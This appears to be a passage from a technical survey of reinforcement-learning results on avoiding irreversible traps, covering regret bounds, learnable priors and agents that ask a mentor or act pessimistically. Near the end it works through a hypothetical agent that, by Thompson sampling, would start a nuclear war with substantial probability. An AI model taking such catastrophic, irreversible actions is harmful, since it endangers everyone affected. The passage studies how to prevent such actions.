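Finite ergodic MDPs and prediction tasks are value-stable. An infinite row of arms is not value-stable if the first arm always gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the agent can only pull the arm in front of it or move one arm up or down. After k moves up, the agent needs k moves to return. It can still reach an average reward of 1 eventually, but the loss is proportional to k. If moving down took the agent straight back to the first arm, the environment would be value-stable.

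The paper proves a weaker result for environments where the agent can always recover, but perhaps only slowly. For a countable class of such environments, a single policy's average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, but may drop again in between.

Another example shows why the speed matters. Action a always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment ν₀, action b always gives 0. In νₛ, b gives 1 once the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a altogether. An agent that makes runs of b this long infinitely often in ν₀ has an average reward of at most 1/4 at the end of each run, when it could have 1/2. An agent that stops making them misses the higher reward in some νₛ. So no policy's average reward converges to the best value with probability 1 in all these environments.

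Expected regret is easier to keep sublinear here. Suppose that, like the earlier agent B, the agent spends the whole period from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 on the worse-looking action b with probability 1/n, and otherwise takes a. It follows this rule until b yields a reward. In ν₀, the probability of trying b becomes low enough for expected regret to be sublinear. In every νₛ, the agent discovers the reward with probability 1 and then keeps collecting it.

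The class also has to be countable, or at least restricted in some other way. The class of all deterministic sequences is uncountable, and each prediction task in it is value-stable. But for every deterministic predictor, the class contains a sequence on which the predictor is wrong at every step.

### Priors that contain traps

Kosoy's statement that priors with traps are generally unlearnable refers to a Bayesian version of regret, which averages the agent's loss over the prior:

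Σ w(ν) · (V*(ν) − V(π, ν)).

A prior is learnable if we can choose a policy for each γ so that this average goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The prior that gives equal weight to the deterministic slot machines L and R is learnable, because the lowest average loss under it is (1 − γ)/2.

With equal weights on μ₁ and μ₂, the average loss is 1/2 for every policy and every γ. If μ₁ has weight 0.99, the agent should take β, and its average loss is 0.01. Increasing γ does not reduce this loss, so the prior is still unlearnable, although the agent does well on average.

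Serious mistakes that the agent can undo cause a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. Most regret bounds contain the diameter, the bias span or some other measure of how much harm a mistake can do, so the worst possible mistake determines the guarantee. If an MDP has a diameter of 100, adding one dead end that takes 10,000 steps to leave makes UCRL's bound about a hundred times larger, even if the agent has no reason to go there. Kosoy calls such places "quasi-traps" and hopes to get better bounds from agents that treat them as cautiously as real traps.

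This would mean giving up the optimism UCRL relies on, because an optimistic agent that enters a trap finds out too late that it was wrong. Kosoy suggests that an agent should be optimistic where a test would lose little reward and pessimistic where it would lose a lot. This requires the agent to tell the two cases apart before it acts. A helper can provide this knowledge, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses one to guarantee sublinear regret even in MDPs with traps.

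## Guarantees that use a helper or a cautious agent

In the two-action example, an agent on its own has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. If the agent has a helper who knows which environment it is in, it can ask once before the first step and take the action the helper names. It then gets reward 1 forever in either environment, so its regret is 0. If asking takes up one step without reward, its regret is 1 however long it runs.

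Suppose instead that the helper names the wrong action with probability 0.1. An agent that follows this advice ends up in the trap one time in ten, so its expected regret over m steps is m/10 in both environments. This is a fifth of the expected regret of an agent that chooses by coin toss, but it still grows linearly with m.

Asking more questions helps if the helper's errors are independent and the agent can ask them all before it acts. The majority of three answers is wrong with probability 2.8%, and the majority of 21 answers with probability 0.00014%. Over a million steps, asking 21 questions lowers the expected regret from 100,000 to about 1.4. But if the helper has a mistaken belief and gives the same answer every time, the expected regret remains m/10. In the protocols below, the agent gets at most one answer per step, so it cannot take a majority vote before an irreversible action.

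In larger environments, the agent also has to decide when to ask, and it should need less help as it learns.

### An adviser who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies finite MDPs in which the agent, at each step, either acts itself or delegates to an adviser, who acts in its place. After delegating, the agent sees the adviser's action and the next state.

The agent considers N hypotheses, each of which combines a possible MDP with a possible adviser. Under every hypothesis, the adviser meets two conditions in every state:

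- The adviser never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and so never enters a trap.
- With a probability greater than some ε, the adviser takes an action that is optimal for a very patient agent.

The second condition is weak. On a two-armed slot machine, no pull does lasting harm, so an adviser who pulls arms at random meets both conditions for any ε below 1/2. An agent that always delegated to this adviser would have linear regret. To avoid this, the agent has to do better than the adviser while using the adviser's choices as evidence of what is safe.

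Kosoy's algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and plan to follow its optimal policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take it in the current state according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the weights, treating the adviser's choices as evidence too, and discard any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η.

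(If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it takes safe actions or delegates until the next draw.)

In the two-action example, the hypotheses are μ₁ with an adviser who takes β, and μ₂ with an adviser who takes α. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, it plans an action that the adviser would never take under the other hypothesis, so it delegates, and the adviser takes the right action.

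A regret bound is possible because the agent can expect to learn something from every delegation. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, which the agent has drawn, the adviser takes the planned action with probability 0.1, and under the second, the adviser never takes it. If the adviser takes the action, that refutes the second hypothesis, and the agent can use the action from then on. If the adviser has not taken it after 44 delegations, the weight of the first hypothesis falls below η = 0.01 and the agent discards it. The probability of discarding the first hypothesis when it is true is about 1%.

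In general, the expected information from a delegation is at least of order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times on average. With suitable choices of η and of the time between draws, its regret under every hypothesis is below

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and τ measures how much reward the agent can lose through a reversible mistake. Regret is the optimal value at the start minus the agent's value, so it lies between 0 and 1. It goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The number of delegations grows only like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), which is 100, apart from the other factors, for an agent that looks about 100 million steps ahead.

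The bound is informative only for extremely patient agents. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, and leaving out C, it falls below 1 when 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 55 million. The designer also has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular γ.

### Asking about unfamiliar situations

In a finite MDP, an agent could eventually ask for help in every state, but in most real settings the same state rarely recurs. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that receives a new input at every step and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Every action carries some risk of catastrophe, and the agent never observes that risk.

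Regret here is the mentor's probability of getting through T steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's. The aim is for total regret, not just the average per step, to go to zero as T grows. The number of questions the agent asks must also grow more slowly than T.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a mentor who is perfectly safe. An agent that never asks is a special case. An example with a million steps shows why:

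1. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Divide this range into 10,000 equal sections, and choose at random which of two actions is safe in each section. Advice about one section is then useless in the others.
2. The wrong action carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of a section, at 1/20,000, and averages 1/40,000.
3. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain in which it has never asked. It can only guess there, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times.
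4. Its probability of getting through all million steps is about 0.001%, while the mentor's is 100%.

A positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that advice carries over to similar inputs, meaning that using the mentor's answer for an input at distance s from the current one changes the risk by at most L · s, for some constant L. This assumption also holds in the example, so it is not sufficient on its own.

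The other assumption is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every combination of the two actions. If a mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, the class of such policies has dimension 1. In the example with sections, the dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as T grows. (A finite VC dimension is enough only if chance plays a sufficient part in choosing the inputs. If an adversary can choose them freely, the theorem requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.)

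Under these assumptions, the agent can keep a weighted list of candidate policies and lower the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It occasionally asks for help at random. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen for any recorded input close to the current one. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar inputs limit the risk of each mistake.

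If the inputs have n dimensions and the agent runs for T steps, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. For one dimension and a million steps, these formulas give 100,000 questions and a regret of 0.01.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the method to MDPs with traps and infinitely many states, where the agent also has to collect reward. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state.

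The agent's regret is at most about T times the total risk that it adds by departing from the mentor's behaviour, because one irreversible mistake can lose at most about T units of reward. The regret is therefore sublinear if the total added risk goes to zero. For one dimension, a million steps and L = 1, the calculation looks like this, again without the other factors:

1. The agent asks about 32,000 random questions and makes around 32 mistakes.
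2. It treats a state as unfamiliar if the nearest relevant recorded state is more than 0.001 away, so each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk.
3. The total added risk is about 0.032, and the regret is at most about 32,000, or 3.2% of the highest possible reward.

In n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For ten dimensions and a million steps, both figures are about 530,000. Reducing the average regret to 0.1 per step would take about 10²² steps, because the agent needs advice about all parts of a large space. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the full state and measure distances between states perfectly, which in practice would require a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

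### Acting on the worst plausible environment

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) return to general environments, whose behaviour may depend on the whole past. Their agent adds environments to a set in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then follows the policy whose lowest value across these environments is highest. This reverses the rule of Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which acts on the most favourable environment.

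The pessimistic agent gives up most exploration, even where exploring is harmless. In the earlier slot machine example, the left arm always pays 0.3, the right arm always pays either 1 or 0, and γ = 0.9. In the worst case, trying the right arm once and then returning to the left is worth 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27, which is less than 0.3, so the pessimistic agent stays with the left arm. With β = 0.95, it stays there even if the probability that the right arm pays 1 is 94%, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent tries the right arm if that probability is above 4.1%.

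A mentor therefore has to do the exploring. At each step, the agent draws an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that environment. The agent lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is 0. In the two-action example with equal weights, the pessimistic value is 0 at the start because each action has value 0 in one of the environments.

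Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's classes contain the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the true rewards stay above some positive number. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent asks with a probability that goes to zero, and the pessimistic policy π satisfies

lim inf (V(π, μ, hₜ) − V(π_m, μ, hₜ)) ≥ 0 as t → ∞,

where π_m is the mentor's policy. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would by taking over from the agent's current position. The theorem does not compare the agent with a mentor who has been in control from the start, and it gives no rate.

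A separate safety theorem uses the same device as the dogmatic prior. For any kind of event that has not happened yet, there is a copy of the true environment that gives reward 0 forever once the event occurs. The agent cannot tell the two apart until then. If the copy is among the environments the agent considers, the worst-case value of causing the event is 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

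The probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's prior weight. If w is 0.001, setting β to 0.99999 keeps this probability to at most 1%. The designer does not have to define the event or be able to recognize it, but some program with limited time and memory must be able to detect it. The same rule also makes the agent avoid beneficial events that are unprecedented.

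The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives reward 1 and one that gives 1/2. The agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time. For complex environments, Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that the agent would often outperform people. Their reason is that people overlook many patterns that they could infer with 99% certainty from their own observations.

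An agent called Mentee has similar long-run guarantees. Cohen and colleagues proposed it after showing that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee lets a mentor explore, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee collected more reward than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

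### What the helper has to know

In all these results, the helper must already know, or at least act as if they knew, which actions lead into traps, because the agent could not have learned this safely. Kosoy argues that this knowledge exists for any task that people can perform. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so it is easier to let a person take part in the learning than to program the knowledge into the agent. This argument does not cover tasks that nobody has yet learned to do safely.

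The guarantees also differ in what they require of the helper, as the two-action example shows when the helper chooses the wrong action.

| Result | The agent is compared with | If the helper chooses the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | the best policy, from the start | the theorem does not apply |
| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | the mentor, from the start | regret is 0, because the mentor enters the trap too |
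| Cohen and Hutter | the mentor, from the agent's current position | the difference is 0 from the second step on |

An agent can thus satisfy a guarantee relative to the mentor and still lose m/10 against the best policy. Plaut and colleagues note that their own guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. For example, a mentor with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per step has only about a 0.005% chance of getting through a million steps without one, so even an agent that is certain to fail has almost no regret. They think high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

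Kosoy's agent can far outperform its adviser, but only if the adviser never takes even a small risk of entering a trap. Suppose the adviser is a driver who occasionally runs a red light, usually without an accident. The first time the adviser runs one, the agent discards every hypothesis under which the adviser never runs red lights, and from then on treats running them as safe. If the adviser never takes some excellent action, the agent learns not to take it either.

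The helper need not be able to explain or even recognize every danger. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor watching an agent may fail to see that a sequence of actions is leading to disaster, even if the supervisor would never act that way. A helper who chooses the actions only has to behave safely, and habit may be enough for that. But habit is less reliable in situations the helper would never have got into without the agent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* addresses this with a bound showing that the agent is unlikely to end up in much worse states than the helper would have reached alone.

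### Traps for a whole civilization

Humanity has no mentor to ask about dangers nobody has faced. In a discussion of her research agenda, Kosoy suggested that humanity has avoided such traps mainly because its environment is favourable. One person or a small group can rarely do irreversible harm to everyone, and large groups rarely coordinate on trying something very unusual. On this view, human history resembles a learning process in which each life is one attempt and later generations learn from earlier ones.

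A critic replied that people also avoid traps by thinking ahead. Dealing with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required scientific knowledge that no individual could have discovered alone. People also can't learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error, because exploring thoroughly would include starting wars to test theories of deterrence.

Kosoy answered that a learning agent need not try an action if it already has enough evidence that the action is disastrous. She also thought CFCs were weak evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time, because, as far as she knew, governments acted only after some damage was apparent.

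The critic then imagined an agent that assigns a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial, for instance because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. A Thompson sampling agent would start a war with probability 5% at each draw, so the chance of it doing so within 14 draws is over 50%. Kosoy proposed a prior that gives more weight to environments in which learning succeeds. This prior would give little weight to environments where war is beneficial, because an agent that starts out peaceful would do badly in them. The critic called this a hack because it relies on the assumption that the world is generally favourable to the agent, not on knowledge of how the world works.

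Kosoy also suggested that exploration might proceed in layers. Evolution, humanity and individual people would be successively more powerful learners, each starting with the knowledge of the one before. This assumes that studying one layer always provides enough knowledge to explore the next safely. She acknowledged that this might amount to little more than assuming the prior is learnable. The critic did not expect the real world to satisfy such an assumption, and concluded that asymptotic optimality is a suitable goal for limited optimization problems but not for steering a civilization.
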